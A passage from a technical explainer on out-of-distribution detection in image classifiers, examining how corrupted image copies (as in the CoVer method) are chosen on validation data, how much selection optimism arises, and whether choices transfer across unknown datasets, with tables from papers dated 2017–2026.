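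A medium strength may not be a safe compromise either. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares low, medium and high strengths of image alteration for models that answer questions about pictures. Medium did slightly worse than the other two. The proposed reason is that mild changes preserve the meaning and strong ones add useful variety, while medium ones disturb the model without adding enough variety. The differences were marginal and the task was not detection, so this is only a hint that performance can dip at medium strength.

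For an averaged score, a large drop in MSP is a poor criterion on its own for choosing a corruption. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, a 2026 paper on satellite and aerial images, compared noise, three sizes of blur, brighter and darker images, higher contrast, a 90-degree rotation and a blanked-out square. The largest blur lowered MSP the most, and rotation and the blanked-out square barely changed it. The researchers chose blur because they wanted images that would make the members of an ensemble disagree.

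### The copy alone and the copy in the average

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 corruption types at severity 5. When they scored only the corrupted copy, every type did worse than the original image, with FPR95 ranging from 50.33% for brightness to 96.47% for elastic transform. Averaging that score with the original image's score made eight of the types better than the original alone. Contrast improved the most, with FPR95 falling from 88.6% to 37.0%.

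How well a corrupted copy performs alone partly predicts how well it performs in the average. Rankings of the 18 types by these two measures have a correlation of about 0.71. Contrast is the biggest exception, ranking twelfth alone but second in the average. Screening corruptions by how well their copies did alone would probably have discarded one of the best.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports much smaller effects of corruption on the same CLIP model. Most kinds of noise and blur had a limited effect on AUROC even at high intensities, though impulse noise had a more noticeable one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gaussian noise at severity 5 cut the AUROC of the copies from 90.76% to 61.41%. The two experiments may use different intensity scales or corrupt different images, so it would be unwise to treat either result as typical of CLIP.

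### Adding more corruptions

Zhang and colleagues also built up sets of one to six corruptions, adding one type at a time. They did this twice at severity 1 and twice at severity 2, starting from a different type each time. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Corrupted copies | Severity 1, from contrast | Severity 1, from defocus blur | Severity 2, from brightness | Severity 2, from defocus blur |
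|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.64 | 38.13 | 41.16 | 37.56 |
| 2 | 41.52 | 38.26 | 40.50 | 37.66 |
| 3 | 40.82 | 37.77 | 39.65 | 39.04 |
| 4 | 40.73 | 38.56 | 38.87 | 38.01 |
| 5 | 40.04 | 38.11 | 37.92 | 37.24 |
| 6 | 39.22 | 38.23 | 37.46 | 37.49 |

Every set beat the uncorrupted score. Each added copy helped when the starting type was weak, but five more copies made almost no difference when it was defocus blur, already one of the best types at these severities. At severity 2, the gap between the two starting points shrank from 3.6 points with one copy to almost nothing with six.

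The results converge partly because the two sets of six share five types at each severity, so the convergence is weaker evidence than it seems that adding types protects against a poor first choice. All the types in the table also come from the seven that did best on average in the single-corruption experiment, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a set included impulse noise or strong elastic transforms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CoVer is more sensitive to severity than to the number of corruptions, which is fair for sets of good candidates.

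Contrast at severity 4, contrast at severity 5 and fog at severity 5, each used as a single copy, had lower error than all 24 sets in the table, so adding copies did not give the lowest error. A single copy also takes the least computation.

### Other detectors and backbones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether one corruption could serve several detectors by giving six of them one extra copy of each image, with brightness at severity 1. ReAct, DICE and ASH-B, which clip or discard parts of the network's computation, ran on ResNet-50. Plain MSP, CLIPN and NegLabel ran on CLIP, and the last two also compare the image with descriptions of what it is not. The last column gives each detector's result with the corruptions that Zhang and colleagues selected for it on validation data.

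| Detector | FPR95, no corruption | With brightness 1 | With selected corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.43 | 28.10 | 25.51 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 31.66 | 29.19 |
| ASH-B | 39.04 | 30.55 | 26.53 |
| MSP on CLIP | 42.73 | 41.49 | 36.62 |
| CLIPN | 29.66 | 27.82 | 26.04 |
| NegLabel | 26.11 | 24.99 | 24.01 |

Slight brightening helped all six detectors, by between 1.1 and 8.5 points. For five of them, it gave at least half the improvement of the selected corruptions, but for MSP on CLIP it gave only about a fifth. (The paper also gives 34.88% for CoVer on this model, which would make that share smaller.) A mild default can therefore provide a good part of the benefit, and careful selection improved results by another one to five points. However, brightness also appears in the selected sets of five of the six detectors, so it was not an arbitrary default.

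The benefit also depends on the backbone. CoVer lowered FPR95 by 8.6 points on AltCLIP, a relative of CLIP, but by only 1.0 point on a CLIP model with larger image patches. Zhang and colleagues list the selected corruptions by detector, not by backbone, so choosing them separately for each backbone might have narrowed the difference.

Even with the same copies, detection performance depends heavily on what the detector computes from them. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) add random noise to each image several times and combine the median and spread of the resulting scores. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the median alone had an average AUROC of 83.7% over six unknown sets, and the spread alone had 70.5%.

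*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for detection research and tests Gaussian noise at five strengths on a ResNet-18. Stronger noise generally made detection worse. The exception was KNN, a score based on the distance to the nearest known examples in the network's feature space, which improved at the two highest strengths on all but the nearer unknowns. The noise was meant to simulate bad images, and the detector did not average over copies, but the result shows that the same strength can make detection worse with one score and better with another.

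The direction of the effect may not be stable either. *GEPC* (2026) describes a detector that measures how consistently a diffusion model, a type of image generator, responds to transformed inputs. The raw inconsistency was higher for known images on some pairs of datasets and higher for unknown images on others. In one comparison of transformations, the researchers therefore reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. This is reasonable for checking whether a signal exists, but anyone using the detector in practice has to know beforehand which direction means "unknown".

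### A flip that helps one network and hurts another

Older results on endoscopy images show the same dependence on the backbone. In *TTA-OOD*, Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT-small) to recognise three healthy landmarks in the digestive tract. The unknown images showed diseased or treated tissue. Their detector scores only the altered image, whereas CoVer also averages in the original.

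Pokhrel and colleagues tested seven alterations with six scores on both ResNet-18 and ViT-small. A horizontal flip lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 43.28% to 40.18% on ResNet-18, but raised it from 43.12% to 44.34% on ViT-small. The table shows how many scores improved in FPR95.

| Alteration | ResNet-18 | ViT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Vertical flip | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
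| Colour jitter | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Both flips | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Horizontal flip and colour jitter | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Vertical flip and colour jitter | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Both flips and colour jitter | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

FPR95 rose in 30 of these 84 comparisons, although Pokhrel and colleagues write that augmentation consistently improves all the detection methods. Many of the changes are also too small to trust. The test set has only 600 known images, so the 30 least confident ones determine the threshold, and a difference of a point or two could be chance.

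Inverting the colours did much more damage. On ResNet-18, it raised the FPR95 of MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as its score, from 43.04% to 58.88%. Equalising the image, which spreads out its brightness values, worsened FPR95 to 46.88% but slightly improved AUROC, from 86.04% to 86.43%, so whether it helped depends on the measure.

A flip can also change what an image means. Gursoy and Mansard warn that flips are unsafe for classes that involve orientation, digits or readable text.

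### When altered copies damage the prediction itself

Confidence scores come from the same outputs as the classifier's predictions, so it matters whether the alterations make those predictions less accurate. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* reports tests of four models on three datasets of medical images, each image only 28 by 28 pixels. The task was ordinary classification, without unknown inputs. Averaging predictions over 50 randomly altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. ResNet-18 had both the largest loss, from 87.0% to 55.4% on images of colon tissue, and the only gain, from 74.2% to 75.8% on skin images.

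Accuracy depended on the type of alteration. ResNet-18 was 95.7% accurate on the original blood-cell images. With 25 copies, its accuracy fell to 90.1% under changes to colour and sharpness and to 88.1% under flips, rotations and crops. Using both kinds together reduced it to 85.4%.

The proposed explanation is batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside many networks. During training, each normalization layer records the mean and variance of the signals it receives. At test time, it subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored standard deviation. These networks were trained on unaltered images, so altered copies produced signals that didn't match the stored values, and each layer passed a distorted signal to the next. Averaging can't remove a distortion that all the copies share. This explanation fits the main results, in which accuracy dropped sharply with one altered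 copy and recovered only partly as the number of copies grew to 100. However, the paper's abstract says that more copies made the loss worse.

A follow-up experiment tested the batch normalization explanation by re-estimating the stored values from altered images. On blood cells with ten copies, this correction cut ResNet-18's loss from 7.2 points to 1.3, but on colon tissue it made results worse. Batch normalization can't fully explain the losses, because the two simplest models don't use it and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells.

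Including the original image in the average helped most when there were few copies. It reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 points to 2.6 with one altered copy, but only from 9.2 to 7.2 with ten. When CoVer uses twelve corrupted copies, the original makes up only a thirteenth of the average.

These results probably carry over better to small convolutional networks than to CLIP's ViT-B/16, which takes larger images and does not use batch normalization. The negative result for CLIP is milder. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports that AugMix, which blends several chains of image changes, improved accuracy little or not at all over random crops and flips on most datasets, and lowered it on some.

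### When the worst corruption was the best

The corruption that did worst in CoVer's experiment worked best in an older method. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, used corruptions to train the classifier, not to alter its inputs at test time. They first measured how often an ordinary classifier recognised known images under each corruption. They then trained a new classifier on clean and corrupted images together, using that accuracy as the target probability for the true class. For example, if the first classifier was right 40% of the time under strong fog, the new one learned to give the true class a probability of 0.4 on images with strong fog. The aim was a network that becomes less certain as images become less like the known ones.

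With CIFAR-100 as the known set, training on elastic transforms alone gave an FPR95 of about 22%, by far the best result for a single type. Contrast alone gave about 73%, barely better than the 75% of ordinary training. In CoVer's experiment, contrast produced the best single result and elastic transform the worst. But impulse noise did poorly in both experiments. It did harm at every severity in CoVer and was the worst single type for training. Combinations were unpredictable here too. Adding pixelation and JPEG compression to elastic transforms raised FPR95 to about 42%, but using all 15 types lowered it to 14%.

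Elastic transform may have done so well in one setting and so badly in the other because the corrupted images play different roles. In training, they stand in for unknown inputs, so it can help if they no longer look like the known classes. In CoVer's average, the corrupted copy of a known image must keep enough of its content for the model to stay fairly confident. Techapanurak and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their networks were also small and trained on 32-pixel images, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a current model such as CLIP would respond to the same training.

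## How is validation data used to make the choice?

Developers can't work out the best corruption in advance, so they test candidate configurations on a set of images held aside as validation data and keep the one that best separates known from unknown images. The unknown validation images stand in for those the detector will receive later, so the choice depends heavily on their source and number.

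### The procedure

A careful selection has five steps:

1. Write down the candidate configurations, including the option of using no corruption.
2. Set aside known and unknown validation images that will play no part in the final test.
3. Run each image and its corrupted copies through the network and store the scores.
4. For each candidate, average the relevant scores and compute AUROC or FPR95.
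5. Freeze the best candidate, set its threshold and test it once on new images.

Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the list of candidates, and $V_k$ and $V_u$ for the known and unknown validation images. The choice is then

$$\hat C=\underset{C\in\mathcal{C}}{\arg\min}\;\widehat{\text{FPR95}}(C;V_k,V_u)$$

where the hat on FPR95 marks an estimate from a limited sample. With AUROC, one takes the maximum instead.

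The list should include "no corruption" because a search that has to pick a corruption will pick one even if all of them make detection worse. There are too many possible sets of corruptions to list them all, so one practical option is a greedy search, which starts with the best single corruption and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the validation result most. Building a set of twelve from CoVer's 90 corruptions this way takes 1,014 comparisons (90 + 89 + ... + 79), which can be done in a few moments if the scores are stored. A greedy search can miss corruptions that only work well together, but it gives the developer a definite rule to write down beforehand.

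The developer must run the final test only once. If they try the runner-up after a poor result, they are using the test images as validation images, and the next result will look better than it should. Published results can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues published the test results of all 90 single corruptions and offered them as general guidance. Anyone who picks contrast at severity 4 from that list and then reports its performance on the same four unknown sets has used the test data to choose the corruption.

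### Setting the threshold is a separate job

The developer can set a configuration's threshold using only known images, although choosing the configuration also requires unknown ones. The threshold is placed so that 5% of the known validation images have an averaged score below it. Each configuration needs its own threshold because corrupted copies usually lower the average, so a threshold meant for uncorrupted images would reject too many known ones.

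Known images can't pick the configuration by this route, since every candidate accepts 95% of them by construction.

The known images should also be ones the network did not train on. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so a threshold based on those would be too high and reject more than 5% of new known images. Even then, the acceptance rate is only approximate. With 1,000 untrained-on images, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a threshold meant to accept 95% will usually accept between 93.6% and 96.4%.

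### How CoVer used SVHN

For every detector that they combined with CoVer, Zhang and colleagues selected the corruptions with ImageNet as the known set and SVHN, the house numbers, as the unknown one. They give a few examples of the selection for MSP on ResNet-50:

| Corruption | AUROC | FPR95 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.45 | 13.80 | |
| Brightness | 98.81 | 6.36 | yes |
| Fog | 98.83 | 6.52 | yes |
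| Motion blur | 98.62 | 7.69 | yes |
| Spatter | 95.87 | 28.03 | no |
| Impulse noise | 94.71 | 29.74 | no |
| Snow | 89.43 | 56.47 | no |

SVHN clearly separates the helpful corruptions from the harmful ones here. Brightness cuts the error by more than half, while snow quadruples it.

SVHN is much less useful for ranking the helpful corruption types. House numbers look so unlike ImageNet photographs that AUROC is already 97.45% without corruption, which leaves at most 2.55 points to gain. The three selected types lie within 0.21 points of each other. Fog has the best AUROC and brightness the best FPR95, but the two differ by only 0.16 points in FPR95. Even with all 26,032 images in SVHN's standard test set, each FPR95 figure would have a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

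The examples also leave out the severities, which matter a lot for some types, and the paper doesn't explain how the sets were built from the winning single types. These are the sets Zhang and colleagues chose. MCM is the usual name for MSP on CLIP, and LoCoOp is a method that fine-tunes CLIP.

| Detector | Selected corruptions (severities) | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | contrast (3) | 1 |
| DICE | brightness, Gaussian blur, saturate, fog (1 and 2) | 8 |
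| DICE with ReAct | brightness (1 and 2) | 2 |
| ASH-B, ASH-S | brightness (1 and 2) | 2 |
| MCM, LoCoOp | brightness, Gaussian blur, motion blur, saturate, defocus blur, fog (1 and 2) | 12 |
| CLIPN | brightness, saturate (1) | 2 |
| NegLabel | brightness, saturate (1 and 2) | 4 |

Oddly, adding ReAct to DICE reduces the number of selected copies from eight to two, and neither of them is the single copy selected for ReAct alone. This may reflect real differences between the detectors, or it may result from many candidates being nearly tied.

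Only seven of the 18 corruption types appear in these sets, and they are the same seven that did best on average when Zhang and colleagues tried single corruptions with CLIP on the four test sets. SVHN may be a good guide to which types work, or the researchers may have already known the test results when they decided which types to combine. The full ranking on SVHN would help settle this, but the paper includes only the examples above.

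Zhang and colleagues selected corruptions for each detector but kept the competing methods at their original settings. They remark that one competitor, NNGuide, did badly on CLIP partly because its settings need to be selected again for each model. Tuning CoVer but not its competitors may therefore account for some of its lead over methods like NNGuide.

### From the same source to separate classes

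Researchers were tuning detectors on unknown images well before CoVer. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which makes a tiny change to each image before scoring it. Unlike a blur or a fog, the change depends on the network. ODIN moves every pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the model's confidence:

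$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is MSP with temperature $T$, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives each pixel's effect on $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. The change is meant to raise confidence more for known images than for unknown ones. $\varepsilon$ plays much the same role as severity in CoVer and has to be chosen.

Liang and colleagues tried every combination of 21 perturbation sizes ($\varepsilon$) and 10 temperatures ($T$), 210 pairs in all. The pair $\varepsilon=0$ and $T=1$ is plain MSP, so the search could leave the detector unchanged. For each unknown dataset, they held out 1,000 images, chose the pair with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the remaining images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and unknown images cropped from Tiny ImageNet (small versions of ImageNet photographs), FPR95 fell from 34.7% with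 MSP to 4.3% with the chosen pair.

The tuning and test images came from the same dataset, though no image was used for both, and each dataset got its own settings. To do the same in practice, a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unknown image to expect. Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant".

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that the outliers a developer trains with may not resemble those that turn up in use. They proposed a test with three datasets: one of known images, one of unknown images for tuning, and a different set of unknown images for the final test. CoVer's procedure meets this standard because the house numbers it tunes on are unrelated to the plants, scenes and textures in its test sets.

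The current standard protocol comes from OpenOOD v1.5, whose developers, Zhang and colleagues, are a different team from CoVer's. They require the classes of the unknown validation images to be absent from the unknown test sets:

$$\mathcal{Y}^{\text{val}}_{\text{OOD}}\cap\mathcal{Y}^{\text{test}}_{\text{OOD}}=\varnothing$$

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps validation data separate from test data to avoid overoptimistic results, and it lists ODIN among the earlier methods tuned on test samples. It also acknowledges that the benchmark's first version let some detectors train on unknown classes that later appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

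| Known set | Known validation images | Unknown validation images | Unknown test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1,000, from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | the other CIFAR set, the rest of Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 1,763, from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, the rest of OpenImage-O |

The benchmark's software tries a detector's possible settings, picks the one with the best validation AUROC, and uses it for the final test. CoVer's developers tuned on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, for ImageNet. Doing the same for the CIFAR benchmarks would break the rules, because SVHN is a test set there.

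The validation and test classes are separate, but in each row the validation images come from a collection that also supplies one of the test sets. People gathered and resized the photographs in both sets the same way, and a corruption might happen to suit that process. Results on the other test sets are better evidence that a choice generalizes.

Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow this protocol with a detector that rescales a network's internal activations. The detector's two settings are the percentile that determines which activations count as large and the strength of a penalty. They tried ten values of the first and eight of the second, 80 pairs in all, and chose a pair for each network by validation AUROC. They tuned the competing methods on the same splits, trying from three candidates for ReAct to 108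 for LAPS.

The selected settings differed between networks. The penalty strength was 3 for the two ResNets, 5 or 8 for four other ImageNet networks, and 12 for the remaining four. Since 12 was the largest value tested, an even larger one might have done better on those four. Similarly, when a corruption is selected at severity 5, the top of the standard scale, a stronger version might do better.

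Kim and colleagues need unknown images to choose their two settings, although they present their method as needing no training data and note that access to unknown datasets is often restricted. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also work within the OpenOOD framework, but they tune on artificial unknowns that they make from known data.

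### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Suppose a configuration would accept 40% of all the unknown images of some kind, and a developer measures it on 1,000 of them. If the threshold is exact, the standard error of the measured FPR95 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{1000}}\approx0.0155$$

or about 1.5 points. For a single configuration this does little harm, since the error is as likely to be too high as too low. But picking the lowest of many results favours errors in one direction. Suppose 90 configurations all have a true FPR95 of 40% and their errors are independent. On average, the luckiest will land about 2.47 standard errors below the truth, which is 3.8 points. It will appear to accept 36.2% of unknown images and go on to accept 40%.

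The table gives this optimism, in points of FPR95, for other numbers of images and candidates.

| Unknown images | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 90 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1,763 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates and halves when the number of images quadruples.

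In practice it should be smaller than this, because developers score all the candidates on the same images. If the sample happens to contain many unknown images that look like known ones, every configuration will do badly, and the ranking will hardly change. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can produce a false winner. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $r$, the optimism for 90 candidates with standard error $\sigma$ is about

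$$2.47\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

With $r=0.8$, the 3.8 points shrink to 1.7. CoVer's candidates probably have strongly correlated errors, since every average includes the original image's score. With one corrupted copy, that score makes up half of the average for all 90 candidates.

Shared images also make it easier to compare two candidates, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Say that configuration A accepts 400 of the 1,000 unknown images and B accepts 380. If we treated these as results from separate samples, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be 2.2 points, and we could conclude nothing. But suppose A and B disagree on only 60 images, with 40 accepted by A alone and 20 by B alone. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{60}/1000$, or 0.8 points, and B's lead looks real. (If A and B were the top two of 90, one should still be a little suspicious.)

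The threshold is also estimated from a sample, which the calculation so far has ignored. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores with an FPR95 of 36%, estimating the threshold from 1,000 known images alone gives FPR95 a standard error of about 2.5 points, more than the 1.5 points from 1,000 unknown images. With 5,000 known images, as in OpenOOD's ImageNet split, the error from the threshold falls to 1.1 points. Known images are usually easy to get, so there is little reason to use only a few. AUROC avoids this source of error because it has no threshold, which is a good reason to select by AUROC unless it is close to its maximum, as on SVHN.

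Chance variation this large will not make a very poor corruption rank first, since the best and worst were 20 points apart in CoVer's experiment with CLIP. But the second- to ninth-best of the 90 candidates were within 1.3 points of each other, and those eight could rank in almost any order on a validation set of 1,000 images. Choosing the wrong one of these does little harm, provided the developer reports the result on new images and not the winning validation score. When several candidates are this close, it makes sense to take the one with the fewest copies.

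### Why a bigger validation set may not help

The standard errors above assume that the images are independent draws, which they rarely are. If OpenOOD's 1,000 unknown images for CIFAR are spread evenly over their 20 classes, there are 50 per class, and a detector that accepts one image from a class will probably accept others from it. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between images of the same class multiplies the variance by $1+49\times0.1=5.9$. The 1,000 images then give about as much precision as 170 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 3.8. Adding more images from the same 20 classes would help much less than adding new classes.

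SVHN is an extreme case because its tens of thousands of images are all of house numbers. A developer can use them to learn almost exactly how well a corruption detects house numbers and still know little about how well it detects anything else. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but the validation images still differ from the ones the detector will face.

In the earlier example, one corruption beats the other by 15 points on the first set of unknown images but loses by 6 on the second. Validating on a million images from the first set will make a developer more certain of choosing that corruption, but it won't show that the corruption does worse on the second set.

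An easy validation set can even lead the developer to choose a corruption that makes detection worse on harder images. Plain MSP on ResNet-50 has an FPR95 of 13.8% on SVHN but about 67% on average over CoVer's four test sets. By the earlier formula, narrowing the spread of unknown scores lowers FPR95 when it is below 50% and raises it when it is above 50%. A corruption that did little except narrow that spread would therefore look useful on SVHN but make detection worse on the harder images, however many SVHN images the developer had collected.

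## Does a choice made on one dataset hold on others?

A corruption chosen on one set of unknown images usually still helps on another, but sometimes it makes detection worse than using no corruption at all. Readers can check this in the single-corruption tests by Zhang and colleagues, which include separate results for each of the four unknown sets.

The new images may show different classes from the validation images, resemble the known classes more closely, or come from a worse camera. The developer may also replace the network. The evidence on whether the choice still holds is fairly good for new classes and much thinner for the other changes.

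### From one unknown set to another

Suppose a developer can validate on only one of the four sets. They pick the corruption with the lowest FPR95 there and then use it on the other three. The regret on a target set $T$, after choosing on a validation set $V$, is

$$R(V\to T)=\text{FPR95}_T(\hat C_V)-\min_{C}\,\text{FPR95}_T(C)$$

where $\hat C_V$ is the corruption that won on $V$, and the minimum runs over all 90 single corruptions. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test. The regrets here are a reanalysis of their published figures for MSP on CLIP, with ImageNet as the known set. Each cell gives FPR95, with the regret in brackets.

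| Corruption (severity) | Best on | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.95 (11.7) | 37.57 (5.8) | 44.65 (5.5) | 57.77 (13.9) |
| Speckle noise (5) | iNaturalist | 19.30 (0) | 44.35 (12.6) | 49.75 (10.6) | 56.95 (13.1) |
| Defocus blur (2) | SUN | 28.64 (9.3) | 31.77 (0) | 39.60 (0.4) | 50.25 (6.4) |
| Defocus blur (1) | Places | 29.26 (10.0) | 31.87 (0.1) | 39.19 (0) | 52.22 (8.3) |
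| Contrast (4) | Textures | 20.10 (0.8) | 35.18 (3.4) | 42.13 (2.9) | 43.90 (0) |

Speckle noise was the best of the 90 on iNaturalist but transferred badly. It raised FPR95 by 5.1 points on Places, in addition to the harm on SUN noted earlier. The other three choices helped on every set, so 10 of the 12 transfers improved on the uncorrupted score. Choosing by AUROC would have selected the same four corruptions.

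At severity 5, all four noise types lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist by 7 to 12 points and raised it on SUN by 7 to 13. The scores of the noisy copies alone help explain this. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, CLIP separates ImageNet from iNaturalist with an AUROC of 73.7%, but from SUN with only 56.1%, not much better than guessing. The noise nearly removes the difference in scores between known images and scenes, so averaging in the noisy score does more harm than good on SUN. It is unclear why the noise affects scenes more than plants and animals.

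A choice seems to transfer best between unknown sets that look alike. The best setting for either of the two scene sets, SUN and Places, comes within half a point of the best result on the other. If we rank the 18 corruption types at severity 5 by FPR95, the correlation between the rankings is 0.95 for SUN and Places but −0.10 for SUN and iNaturalist, so at this severity the iNaturalist ranking did not help predict which types would work on scenes.

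Chance can also affect the choice. On iNaturalist, speckle noise (19.3%) was only slightly better than contrast at severity 5 (19.6%) and severity 4 (20.1%). A validation sample of 1,000 images could easily have ranked one of the contrast settings first, and either would have improved detection on all four sets. When candidates are this close, a second set of unknown images is a good way to decide between them.

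Using several validation sets works even better. If the developer chooses by the average over three sets and tests on the fourth, the choice is contrast at severity 4 every time. The table compares the average regret of four approaches.

| How the corruption was chosen | Average regret |
|---|---|
| No corruption | 9.2 |
| Best on one other unknown set | 6.5 |
| Twelve corruptions selected on SVHN | 3.1 |
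| Best on the three other unknown sets | 1.8 |

The last figure is fragile because, with iNaturalist held out, contrast beat defocus blur by only 0.14 points (40.40% against 40.54%). If defocus blur had won, the average regret would have been 3.9. All the regrets are also slightly too high, because the lowest of 90 measured values tends to be low partly by chance. Any general rule would rest on only four unknown sets, two of them nearly interchangeable.

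Of the 50 corruptions that lowered the average FPR95, only 28 lowered it on all four sets, so the average hides some of the harm. Those 28 include every severity of brightness, fog and contrast, along with several mild blurs, but none of the 20 noise settings.

### What choosing on house numbers cost

For MSP on CLIP, the twelve corruptions selected on SVHN gave an average FPR95 of 36.62%, compared with 35.33% for a single contrast copy at severity 4. Relying on house numbers therefore cost 1.3 points, as well as eleven extra passes through the network for each image. This comparison is a little unfair to SVHN, because we know that contrast is the best single corruption only from the test results. (Zhang and colleagues don't list the corruptions behind their lower figure of 34.88%.)

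The twelve copies did better than contrast by 3.2 points on SUN and 2.4 on Places, but worse by 4.3 on iNaturalist and 6.5 on Textures. They improved on the uncorrupted score on all four sets, so for this detector the choice made on house numbers held up reasonably well.

It held up less well for some of the others. Zhang and colleagues give results on each unknown set for nine detectors with their selected corruptions, 36 comparisons in all. FPR95 fell in 32 of them and rose in these four:

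| Detector | Unknown set | FPR95, no corruption | With selected corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | SUN | 20.95 | 28.84 |
| ASH-S | Textures | 11.88 | 13.92 |
| CLIPN | iNaturalist | 21.62 | 23.14 |
| DICE with ReAct | Textures | 28.07 | 28.95 |

The serious problem is with NegLabel, which now lets through over a third more of the unknown images from SUN. Its average FPR95 doesn't show this because it still fell by about 2 points, mainly due to a drop of almost 11 points on Places.

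The results on SUN and Places also moved in opposite directions, which is odd because corruptions usually affect the two alike. In the paper's comparison of these detectors, only NegLabel with CoVer finds Places easier than SUN. The two columns may have been swapped by mistake, but even then FPR95 on SUN would have risen, to 25.65%.

CoVer works differently with NegLabel, which may be part of the reason. The detector compares the known class names with the original image only, and uses the corrupted copies only to measure the match with the unrelated words. A corruption that helps plain MSP on some images may therefore not help when CoVer is used with NegLabel.

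### The tuning data can change which detector looks best

Detectors that don't corrupt their inputs also depend on their tuning data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the settings of such detectors on several of the OpenOOD benchmark's tuning datasets. FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors changed.

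They also tuned on two kinds of artificial unknown image. Noise images consist only of random pixels. Adversarial images are known photographs with tiny changes calculated to increase the network's error. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the known set. NINCO is a set of photographs that OpenOOD counts as near.

| Detector | Tuned on | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
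|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | noise images | 71.15 | 92.30 | 96.03 |
| VRA | adversarial images | 79.35 | 89.97 | 86.00 |
| ReAct | noise images | 81.94 | 96.07 | 92.73 |
| ReAct | adversarial images | 80.46 | 92.40 | 89.73 |
| KNN | noise images | 65.22 | 63.79 | 95.33 |
| KNN | adversarial images | 79.67 | 86.37 | 97.07 |

On Textures, VRA beats ReAct by 3.3 points if both are tuned on noise images, and loses by 3.7 if both are tuned on adversarial ones. A published ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on how well the tuning data suited each one.

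Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings can overfit to artificial images. VRA fits this account. It sets small activations to zero, raises the middle ones and caps the large ones, which takes three settings, while ReAct needs only one. But having few settings is no guarantee of stability. KNN has a single setting here, the number of neighbours, and its AUROC on iNaturalist still changed by 23 points. (With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the two kinds of tuning image gave KNN identical results.)

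Searching over sets of corruptions allows far more freedom than tuning VRA's three settings, so it can overfit at least as much. This is a reason to keep the list of candidates short when the validation images are unlike those the detector will be used on.

### From far unknowns to near ones

Tuning on images far from the known classes can also hurt detection when the test images are near them, as VRA's results show. Noise images are very far from photographs. Of the three ways of tuning that Mondal and colleagues compared, noise images gave VRA its best AUROC on Textures but its worst on both near sets. On SSB-hard, the other near set, AUROC was 64.4%, compared with 72.6% after tuning on adversarial images.

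House numbers are also far unknowns for an ImageNet model, so CoVer's selection could have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested it on several sets of near or otherwise difficult unknowns. Some tests used ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-100, the small subsets mentioned earlier, which contain related classes such as dogs and wolves. In the WaterBirds test, the unknown images show something other than a bird, such as a boat, against the same kind of water background as the known birds.

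| Detector | Known set | Unknown set | FPR95, no corruption | With CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP on CLIP | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00 | 4.10 |
| MSP on CLIP | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.30 | 1.92 |
| MSP on CLIP | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 66.18 | 65.55 |
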